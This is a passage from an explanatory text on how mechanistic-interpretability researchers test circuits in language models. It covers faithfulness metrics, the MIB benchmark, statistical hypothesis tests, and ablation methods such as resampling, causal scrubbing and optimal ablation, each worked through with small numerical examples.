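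The 87% also depends on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in this test, so their "circuit alone" is 26 heads plus every MLP layer. In a separate experiment, they removed all the MLP layers after the first, and the model could no longer do the task.

### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the first of three criteria that Wang and colleagues set for a circuit. They added the others because a faithful circuit can omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. The words "superb" and "brilliant" posed the same problem in the film review.

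Completeness is meant to catch the omission. For any set of components $K$ inside the circuit, the tester removes $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

In the example, if $K$ is the whole first route, removing it leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0. The model still has its second route and scores 3, so the incompleteness is 3. A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every $K$.

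Minimality requires that each component $v$ matter. There must be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference:

$$\text{minimality score} = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

The tester has to remove $K$ first because one route can make another look unimportant. If the circuit contains both, breaking one changes nothing while the other is intact.

Checking every subset of 26 heads at every position is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave low incompleteness. A search that added components to $K$ one at a time to maximize incompleteness found sets that scored up to 3.09, not far below the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Every component passed the minimality test, but for some the effect was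 only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why the extra criteria matter. Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit with half as many heads, omitting the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the naive circuit is better by faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads quickly showed that the naive circuit was less complete, though both circuits did about equally badly under the hardest search.

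### Six choices in a circuit test

Miller and colleagues describe any such test in terms of six choices. The table lists these choices for the indirect-object test, the study by Meng and colleagues, and ACDC, the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| Choice | Indirect-object test | Meng and colleagues | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads | Layers | Heads and MLP layers |
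| Type of component | Nodes | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Mean over ABC prompts | Activation from the clean prompt | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Specific | Specific | All |
| Direction | Ablate | Restore | Ablate |
| Set | Complement | Circuit | Complement |

Granularity is the size of the parts into which the tester divides the model. These parts can be as small as learned "features", which are directions in activation space.

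A node is one of these parts, and an edge is a connection between two of them. Testers can ablate a single edge because all components add their output to the residual stream. Suppose head A contributes 3 to some number in the stream and everything else contributes 4, so later components read 7. To ablate only the edge from A to a later head B, the tester gives B a copy of the stream with A's 3 replaced by 1. B then reads 5, while the other later components still read 7. Ablating A as a node would make every later component read 5.

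The tester can also ablate a whole path from input to output. This isolates a chain of steps even more precisely, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Any head in the circuit could therefore receive information from any earlier head in it, even through connections missing from their diagram. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges.

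Replacing an activation with one recorded on another prompt is called resampling ablation, or activation patching. Tests also differ in which positions they ablate. Name mover heads act at the final word of the prompt, so a test can keep them intact only at that position or at every position. The second option preserves more of the model's activations than Wang and colleagues claimed the circuit needed.

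### Four combinations and their counterparts in images

The last two choices, direction and set, determine what result counts as success. A corrupted prompt, such as an ABC prompt, resembles the clean one but lacks the information that leads to the right answer. For the direction, the tester can start from a clean prompt and put in corrupted activations, or start from a corrupted prompt and put in clean ones. In either direction, the set to change can be the circuit or its complement.

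| Starting prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | Counterpart with pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The model fails the task | Delete the most important pixels |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | The model still does the task | Delete the least important pixels |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model does the task again | Insert the most important pixels |
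| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The model still fails | Insert the least important pixels |

Deleting the least important pixels and inserting the most important ones produce the same image, provided the tester uses the same replacement value. The corresponding tests on circuits can give different results. If the tester restores the clean output of a duplicate token head in a corrupted run, later heads outside the circuit can read that output from the residual stream and help produce the answer. If the tester instead starts from a clean prompt and ablates every edge outside the circuit, information about the names can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit is therefore the more lenient test of whether it suffices. Wang and colleagues used the stricter test, but ablated nodes instead of edges.

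### Algorithms that search for circuits

Finding the indirect-object circuit by hand took a lot of work. Several algorithms now automate the search, and most of them use the effects of ablation to select what belongs in a circuit.

ACDC starts at the output and works towards the input, ablating one edge at a time with activations from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out of the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The drawback is that the model has to run again for every edge.

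Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Let $a_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt, $a'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $m$ the logit difference. The estimated drop in $m$ from ablating the edge between $u$ and a later component $v$ is

$$(a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where the second factor is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. If the activation would fall by 1.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated drop is 0.6. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Suppose instead that $m$ rises by one for each unit of activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, the gradient at the clean value is zero, and EAP predicts no effect. The actual drop is 1.

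EAP-IG reduces this error by using an idea from Integrated Gradients. One version runs the model on several mixtures of the clean and corrupted inputs and averages the gradients. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct drop of 1.

Other algorithms learn a mask over the whole model. Subnetwork Probing gives each node an adjustable value that controls whether it is ablated, and uses gradient descent to ablate as many nodes as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the full model's. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) does something similar for edges. It estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit, and ablates low-probability edges more often or more fully during the search. Because these methods evaluate many ablations together, they can in principle detect when one edge compensates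 for the loss of another, whereas EAP scores each edge separately.

These algorithms search for circuits that do well under ablation, and researchers then use ablation to judge the results. Testing on new prompts can show whether a circuit fits more than the examples used in the search, but the test still isn't independent of the search method. The same concern arose with RISE and its pixel-hiding metrics.

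### From one score to a curve

A single faithfulness score is hard to compare across methods because a larger circuit usually has an advantage. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

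$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with everything ablated. This is the logit difference recovered, measured from the fully ablated model instead of from zero. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Plotting $f$ against the share of edges kept, $k$, gives a curve like an insertion curve for pixels. Mueller and colleagues compute two areas from it, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

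$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A high CPR is good, while the best CMD is 0. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with no edges, 0.8 with 10% of them, 1.2 with 50%, and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.99. Their distances from 1 are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and joining those the same way gives a CMD of 0.19. The circuit that scores 1.2 favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

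Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both what CPR measures and what CMD measures. CPR is suited to finding the components that make the model perform well, while CMD is suited to reproducing everything the model does, including the effects of its negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR by adding the edges with the highest scores first. For CMD, they rank edges by absolute score so that strongly harmful ones are also included.

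*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative components, because these enter the circuit early, lower its faithfulness and raise the CMD. This is mainly a problem for small circuits, since larger ones should also contain the positive components that balance the negative ones.

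The benchmark covers four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and the benchmark ablates the complement with activations from that partner. In the indirect-object task, the partner changes only the third name, so "Nick and John [...] Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Nick and John [...] Bob offered a nail to". Unlike the ABC prompts of Wang and colleagues, this partner keeps the two candidate names, so the ablated components can still pass them on but lose the information about which name was repeated.

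The table shows the CMD of selected methods on the indirect-object task. Lower is better, and a dash means that Mueller and colleagues did not run the method on that model.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (mixed inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
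| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The random control's CMD is close to 0.75, the value the formula gives if a circuit recovers nothing until it contains half of the model's edges and then improves linearly up to the full model. The best methods come close to the full model's logit difference with far fewer edges. However, very small circuits barely affect the CMD. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges take up 1% of the axis, so they can change the CMD by at most 0.01 if their faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. Circuits small enough for a person to understand may well be in this group.

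The version of EAP-IG that mixes inputs did best on average across all tasks by both measures. Results were worse on the harder tasks. On the more difficult set of science questions with Llama, this version's CMD was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random edges. Circuits chosen by node did poorly partly because the benchmark counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly.

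More surprisingly, on Qwen the exact effect of each edge was a worse guide to which edges to keep than EAP's approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Two edges that can replace each other would each get a score near zero, and both might be left out of the circuit.

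Circuits found with activations from the corrupted partner scored better than circuits found with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark itself ablates with the partner's activations. They also trained a small model to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit, and scored how well each method's ranking picked out that circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Here EAP did better with averages (0.78) than with the partner's activations (0.73), the benchmark's overall winner scored 0.71, and the exact effects scored only 0.28. One small artificial model cannot settle which method is best, but the results show that a method with a good CMD is not necessarily the best at recovering a known circuit.

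The benchmark has no general measure of completeness. Some researchers test whether the model fails when the whole circuit is ablated, but Mueller and colleagues consider this a weak signal, because ablating only part of a circuit can also ruin performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used its CMD metric to evaluate a new attribution method on Llama 3.1.

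### Comparing circuits with random circuits

A recovery of 87% sounds high, but the number alone does not show how well other sets of components would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They began with three strict ones:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
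- **Independence.** The tester ablates the circuit and compares the scores of what remains with the full model's scores on the same prompts. If the circuit did all the work, the two sets of scores should be statistically unrelated.
- **Minimality.** The tester adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and measures the change, then repeats this thousands of times. Removing any of the circuit's own edges should matter more than removing at least 90% of these random ones.

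The tests covered six published circuits. Two belong to tiny transformers compiled from a known program. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

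| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | conflicting reports |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but in their appendix they list it among the circuits that fail and report that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the indirect-object circuit came closest to equivalence, outperforming the full model on 24% of prompts, compared with only 3% for the induction circuit.

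A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no difference, and a test with little data will often find none. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The induction data consisted of 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass on independence is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

Because almost every circuit from a trained model fails the strict tests, Shi and colleagues added two that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passes the first if it is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits passed when the random circuits contained 30%.

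This is less demanding than it sounds, because even a random circuit that includes most edges will almost always lack an essential one. If a task depends on 44 edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, the chance that it includes all 44 is about 1%. Shi and colleagues check whether random circuits match a circuit's faithfulness about as often as they contain the whole circuit, which is expected if the circuit is the mechanism. The induction circuit fitted this pattern better than the docstring circuit did.

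A circuit that beats random circuits can still contain edges it does not need. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about half of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit after losing about a fifth. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose as they removed more edges, which they connect with the circuit's negative name movers.

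The second comparison tests whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn only from outside the circuit being tested. The docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model and so could include parts of the circuit.

Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits to see how much they had to ablate to match the damage from ablating the published circuit. When the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, even ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the published circuit on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. A likely reason in the indirect-object case is that a fully overwritten model gives its answer to the corrupted prompt, which is unlikely to favour either of the original names. A mixture of clean and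 corrupted activations can push the model towards the wrong name, and so further from its original answer. The anomaly disappeared when the activations were replaced with zeros.

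## What replaces a removed activation

The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces a component's output, as the anomaly in the tests by Shi and colleagues shows. Below, $a(x)$ is a component's output on the prompt $x$. Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of replacement.

| Ablation | Value that replaces $a(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Gaussian noise | $a(x) + z$, where $z$ is random |
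| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X)]$, the average over a set of prompts |
| Resampling | $a(x')$, the output on another prompt $x'$ |
| Optimal | $a^*$, a constant fitted to keep the ablated model's output close to the original |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation "total" if the replacement is independent of the input $x$. Adding noise to an activation is only a partial ablation, because the sum still includes the original value.

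### One component, five results

Suppose component A outputs a value $a$ that is 9 or 11 equally often. A later part of the network computes $(a - 10) \times b$, where $b$ comes from another component. Before the ablation, $b$ always equals $a - 10$, so the result is always 1, either as $1 \times 1$ or as $(-1) \times (-1)$. The tester then ablates A and leaves $b$ unchanged. Assume the noise has a standard deviation of 3, three times that of A's output.

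| Replacement for A | Result if $b = 1$ | Result if $b = -1$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 10 | 101 |
| Noise | $1 + z$ | $1 - z$ | 9 |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampling (9 or 11) | −1 or 1 | 1 or −1 | 2 |
| Best constant (10) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation overstates A's importance because most of the error comes from losing the constant 10, which contains no information about the prompt. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation around it, but it sets A to a value that A never produces. Resampling uses only values that A does produce, but half of the resulting pairs never occur in normal use, since 9 never accompanies $b = 1$ and 11 never accompanies $b = -1$.

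Li and Janson argue that such impossible combinations are almost unavoidable inside a network. One neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of others in the same layer, so replacing it nearly always creates a combination the model has never produced. They judge a replacement by whether the combination passes misleading information to the later computation.

A small change to the example gives a different ranking. If the later part computes $(a - 10)^2$, the result is again always 1, but now it doesn't matter which of its two values A outputs. Resampling gives 1 and correctly shows no effect. Mean ablation gives 0 and zero ablation gives 100, so both wrongly make A's information look important. The best constant is now 9 or 11 instead of 10.

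### Zeros and noise

Setting an attention head's output to zero stops it from adding anything to the residual stream. This is the simplest ablation to run because it requires no other prompts. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites an example by Nanda and Lieberum, who studied a small network trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They believed the network used a few particular frequencies. Zeroing these greatly increased its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect.

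Replacing activations with zeros is useful for testing what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch, because the ablated parts then contribute nothing, not even a constant. It is less suitable for testing whether a component passes on information about the prompt, because the model may rely on the component's usual output level, as it did on the 10 in the example.

The objection is weaker for models trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because such a model can learn to treat a zero as a missing value. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the model to spread the same work over many components, so that it still functions when some are missing. The measurement may then be accurate, but for a model whose behaviour is harder to locate in particular components. Models trained to handle missing pixels or words have the same problem.

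Meng and colleagues used noise in their 2022 study of factual recall. One of their prompts is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris". They add noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", which are the lists of numbers that represent those words when they enter the model. The noise in each dimension has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restore the original output of one component, or of several neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

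Redwood Research objects that adding noise takes the model off-distribution and may do nothing to an activation much larger than the noise. Meng and colleagues made the second problem less likely by scaling the noise to the embeddings. Noise can still leave much of the information in place. In Li and Janson's experiment with GPT-2 XL, it lowered the average probability of the right answer only from 30.6% to 12.3%.

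### The case for resampling

Researchers at Redwood Research argue that the claim that a component doesn't matter is best understood to mean that its activations contain no information relevant to the task, although the model may depend on their staying within their usual range. People can't mean that the model never uses the component's output, because then replacing that output with an enormous number would change nothing, when in fact it would wreck almost any real model. Taking the activation from a random other prompt tests the more sensible claim directly, because the values keep their usual distribution but lose their connection to the right answer.

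They make three arguments against zeros and means:

- **Unfamiliar values.** The mean of many activations need not resemble any of them, as with the 10 in the example.
- **Accidental gains and losses.** Suppose a model that estimates prices happens to give higher estimates when some irrelevant component is at its mean. On houses that the model usually overprices, mean ablation makes the component look useful. On houses that it underprices, the same ablation makes the component look harmful.
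- **Lost variation.** Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses components 1 and 2, but switches to component 3 if component 2 outputs zero. Zeroing component 2 then has hardly any effect and makes it look irrelevant. A value from another prompt does not trigger the switch, so the model's performance falls. Redwood Research concedes that this example is somewhat unrealistic.

Resampling also has a drawback, because it inserts information about a different prompt. In the example with $(a - 10) \times b$, this made the error twice as large as under mean ablation. If the aim is to measure how much the model loses without A's information, resampling overstates the loss, because the extra error comes from the inserted information.

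Online discussion of the findings by Miller and colleagues turned to whether mean ablation is anything more than a cheap stand-in for resampling. A reader asked whether anyone would want it for another reason. One of the researchers replied that resampling costs no more, since both methods just overwrite activations, and that a mean has the advantage of not pushing the model towards one particular wrong answer. The reader explained that they had been thinking of a costlier procedure, which runs the model with activations from every corrupted prompt and averages the outputs. With $x$ for the activations the tester keeps and $y$ for the replaced ones, the three calculations are:

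$$\underbrace{f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])}_{\text{mean}} \qquad \underbrace{f(x, y)}_{\text{one resample}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]}_{\text{average over resamples}}$$

The reader thought that mean ablation and a single resample both approximate the average over resamples. The mean is exact if the later computation is linear in $y$. For example, with $(a - 10) \times b$, the mean gives 0, and so does averaging the results 1 and −1. With $(a - 10)^2$, the mean gives 0 but the average over resamples is 1. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so the mean can be a poor substitute for that average. The reader and the researcher did agree that the right ablation depends on the question, and that choosing an ablation also defines the task the circuit has to perform.

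Many circuit studies take the replacement activation from a matched prompt instead of a random one. For the greater-than task, the tester changes the first year in the prompt to one ending in "01", so that almost any later year is a valid completion. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. They report that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it, as do Zhang and Nanda in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The method is attractive because the two prompts share nearly all their words, so the replacement seldom conflicts with the rest of the run.

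The same similarity makes the ablation partial, because the replacement still carries much information about the original prompt. Researchers also have to devise matched prompts for each task. That is manageable when the task is to choose between two names, but Li and Janson doubt that suitable pairs exist for some broader behaviours.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually shows which components matter and what each one computes. *Causal Scrubbing* turns such a hypothesis into a set of permitted swaps between activations and tests them together. The hypothesis must match parts of the model with steps of a simpler calculation, and any two activations that are equivalent under it must then be interchangeable.

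Take a small model that receives three numbers and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether at least one of these tests succeeded. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the hypothesis has these consequences:

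| Activation | Can the tester swap it between the two inputs? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3 |
| B | No, because 6 is greater than 3 but 0 is not |
| C | Yes, because it is supposedly irrelevant |
| D | Yes, because at least one test succeeds on each input |

The full procedure makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits:

1. Pick a random input as the reference and start at the model's output.
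2. For each component that supposedly matters to the output, pick a random input that gives the matching step of the hypothesis the same value as the reference does.
3. Use that input as the reference for the component's own inputs, and work back in this way to the start of the model.
4. For everything supposedly irrelevant to a component, take the activations from one further random input.
5. Compute the output from the assembled pieces and record the loss. Repeat with many references and average.

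Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true. The tester picks (8, 0, 4) for D, since D should be true there too. To match (8, 0, 4), the tester then picks an input for A whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and an input for B whose second number is not greater than 3, such as (7, 2, 5). D combines the result of A for the number 4 with the result of B for the number 2. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still true, even though the calculation no longer uses any number from the reference. The swaps of irrelevant activations resemble marginal filling, while the restricted swaps resemble conditional filling, where the hypothesis determines what stays fixed.

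The score compares the loss after scrubbing with the loss of the intact model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the model's loss after the tester shuffles the right answers among the inputs. Suppose $L_{\text{random}}$ is 3.0, the intact model's loss is 1.0 and the scrubbed model's loss is 1.4. The hypothesis then recovers 80%. Like the logit difference recovered, this percentage can be negative or exceed 100.

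Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads test whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third tests whether a bracket ever closes before it opens. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also explained how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it explained this for the third head instead, and 72% when it explained both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. In the most detailed version, a single run could mix activations from 51 inputs.

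The other test concerned induction heads in a two-layer language model. In the standard account, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account recovered only 35% of the loss on text chosen to suit induction. A revised account, which recovered 86%, let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added routes for information about the current position, and treated three heads in the first layer as special cases. The standard account left out much of what the model was doing, though it was not wrong.

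A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them the model uses. The score also compares average losses, so a hypothesis can score perfectly even if the scrubbed model makes quite different errors from the original. Suppose the right answer is always 0, the model outputs $\sin(x)$ and the scrubbed model outputs $\cos(x)$. Over a full cycle, both have an average squared error of one half, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

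Scrubbing can even give the model information. Redwood Research describes a game in which the model tries to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. In half the rounds, the easy ones, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. In the hard rounds, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either kind. A model that can't compute the hash should guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5, and decline to answer in hard ones, averaging 0.25 overall.

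Now suppose the tester uses the false hypothesis that the model outputs its own guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. In a hard round, the tester may swap in any input with the same hypothesized output. Half the time this is another hard round, where the model declines to answer. Otherwise it is an easy round in which the model's guess happens to equal the correct answer to the original question. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard rounds. In easy rounds it averages 0.25, since half the swaps now produce "I don't know". Its overall average is about 2.6, ten times that of the real model.

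The researchers proposed letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. They had no solution for cases where the adversary describes the computation in a way that cannot be combined with the original hypothesis.

### Later criticism of causal scrubbing

In the discussion below the original post, one reader worried that the method sets too high a standard for counting something as a circuit. The researchers acknowledge an inconsistency: they permit swaps only between exactly equal values but accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. If a component represents a continuous quantity, for instance, the method does not allow 2.00 to be swapped for 2.01. They had experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but had not settled how it should combine two hypotheses.

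The procedure can also require a lot of computation, because it follows every path through the hypothesis separately and a component on many paths needs many evaluations. Redwood Research confirmed that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores, since a score of 50% could mean either that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right and lacked minor details. They proposed judging explanations by what they make possible, such as constructing inputs that fool the model, and using the scores only to search for explanations. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still considered the metric the most reasonable available. He wrote that its low scores had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability, and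 he suspected that other researchers avoided it partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that people had used it with decent success on very small models, and that the explanations of modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

One reader asked whether a tester could also make swaps that *should* change the output, and check that it does. The reply was that such swaps might take the model so far off-distribution that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Researchers who use causal abstraction do make such swaps. They change a step in the simple calculation, make the matching change in the model, and compare the two outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory. Causal scrubbing never checks the model's output against the output the hypothesis predicts. A hypothesis can therefore pass if the swaps it permits are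 harmless, even if it doesn't predict what any harmful swap would do.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson divide the damage done by an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give it contradictory signals. Even a natural activation can cause spoofing if it comes from a different prompt.

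One example is a classifier that relies entirely on one component to distinguish two inputs. If the component's information is merely missing, the sensible output is 50% for each class, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If the tester instead inserts the activation from the other input, this removes the same information but also adds false information, so the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and the loss is infinite.

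To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

$L$ measures how far the ablated model's output probabilities are from the full model's. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the estimate starts at the component's mean and is refined by gradient descent, with the model's weights unchanged.

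Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Provably, no other total ablation, meaning one whose replacement is independent of the prompt, can have a lower average loss. A random replacement of this kind is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Since neither replacement contains information about the prompt, any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing, where the replacement misleads the model about the prompt. Optimal ablation may still cause some spoofing, because if a component always sends a strong, specific signal, every available constant may look like information about some prompt.

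The size of the difference has to be found by experiment. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small separately and compared the results with those from matched prompts, which they consider the best of the older methods where suitable pairs exist. The table gives the rank correlation with the matched-prompt results, and the median loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method.

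| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

If the argument about spoofing is right, spoofing caused about two-thirds of the typical loss under mean ablation and more than four-fifths under resampling. Zero ablation exaggerated the losses and ranked the components quite differently. The correlations do not prove that optimal ablation gives the best ranking, because matched prompts have their own biases.

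In circuit searches on the same task, circuits with 1,000 edges had a 32% lower loss with optimal constants than with matched prompts, and the differences from mean ablation and resampling were larger. Li and Janson also compared the circuits that researchers had found by hand with the best circuits of equal size found by search. Under optimal ablation, the loss of the searched circuit was only 29% lower for the indirect-object task and 42% lower for the greater-than task. Under the other ablations, even circuits smaller than the handmade ones had losses 70 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of optimal ablation, because the handmade circuits rest on careful study of the mechanism. The argument depends on these circuits being nearly right, but Shi and colleagues found that some edges can be removed from both without making them less faithful.

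Li and Janson also repeated the factual-recall experiment, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any five layers with noise. Five-layer groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The fitted constant thus singles out a few layers more clearly. The peak is high partly because they fitted a separate constant for each component to make its recovery as large as possible. The fitting cannot explain the low values elsewhere, because it would have raised them if it could.

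### Does fitting a constant amount to retraining?

In optimal ablation, as in retraining, the tester uses the task to adjust some numbers after the removal. Li and Janson compare it to methods for shrinking networks that delete a block and train a constant to replace it. Covering all the attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small requires fitting about 18,000 numbers, while the model's own weights, about 124 million of them, stay fixed.

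A constant is also far more limited than a retrained network. It is the same for every prompt, so it gives the remaining components no information about whether the answer is "John" or "Mary". But if the answer were "Mary" in every test prompt, a well-chosen constant could produce it without any circuit. A balanced set of prompts is therefore more important with a chosen constant than with zeros, which the tester cannot adjust to the task.

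Fitted constants can also activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk for optimal ablation, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. They think it is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping idle mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That may be too optimistic for the indirect-object task, given its backup name mover heads. A low loss shows that the remaining components *can* do the task with suitable constants elsewhere, but not that they do it in the intact model. The same limitation applies to tests that retrain the model.

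### Pruning weight-sparse models

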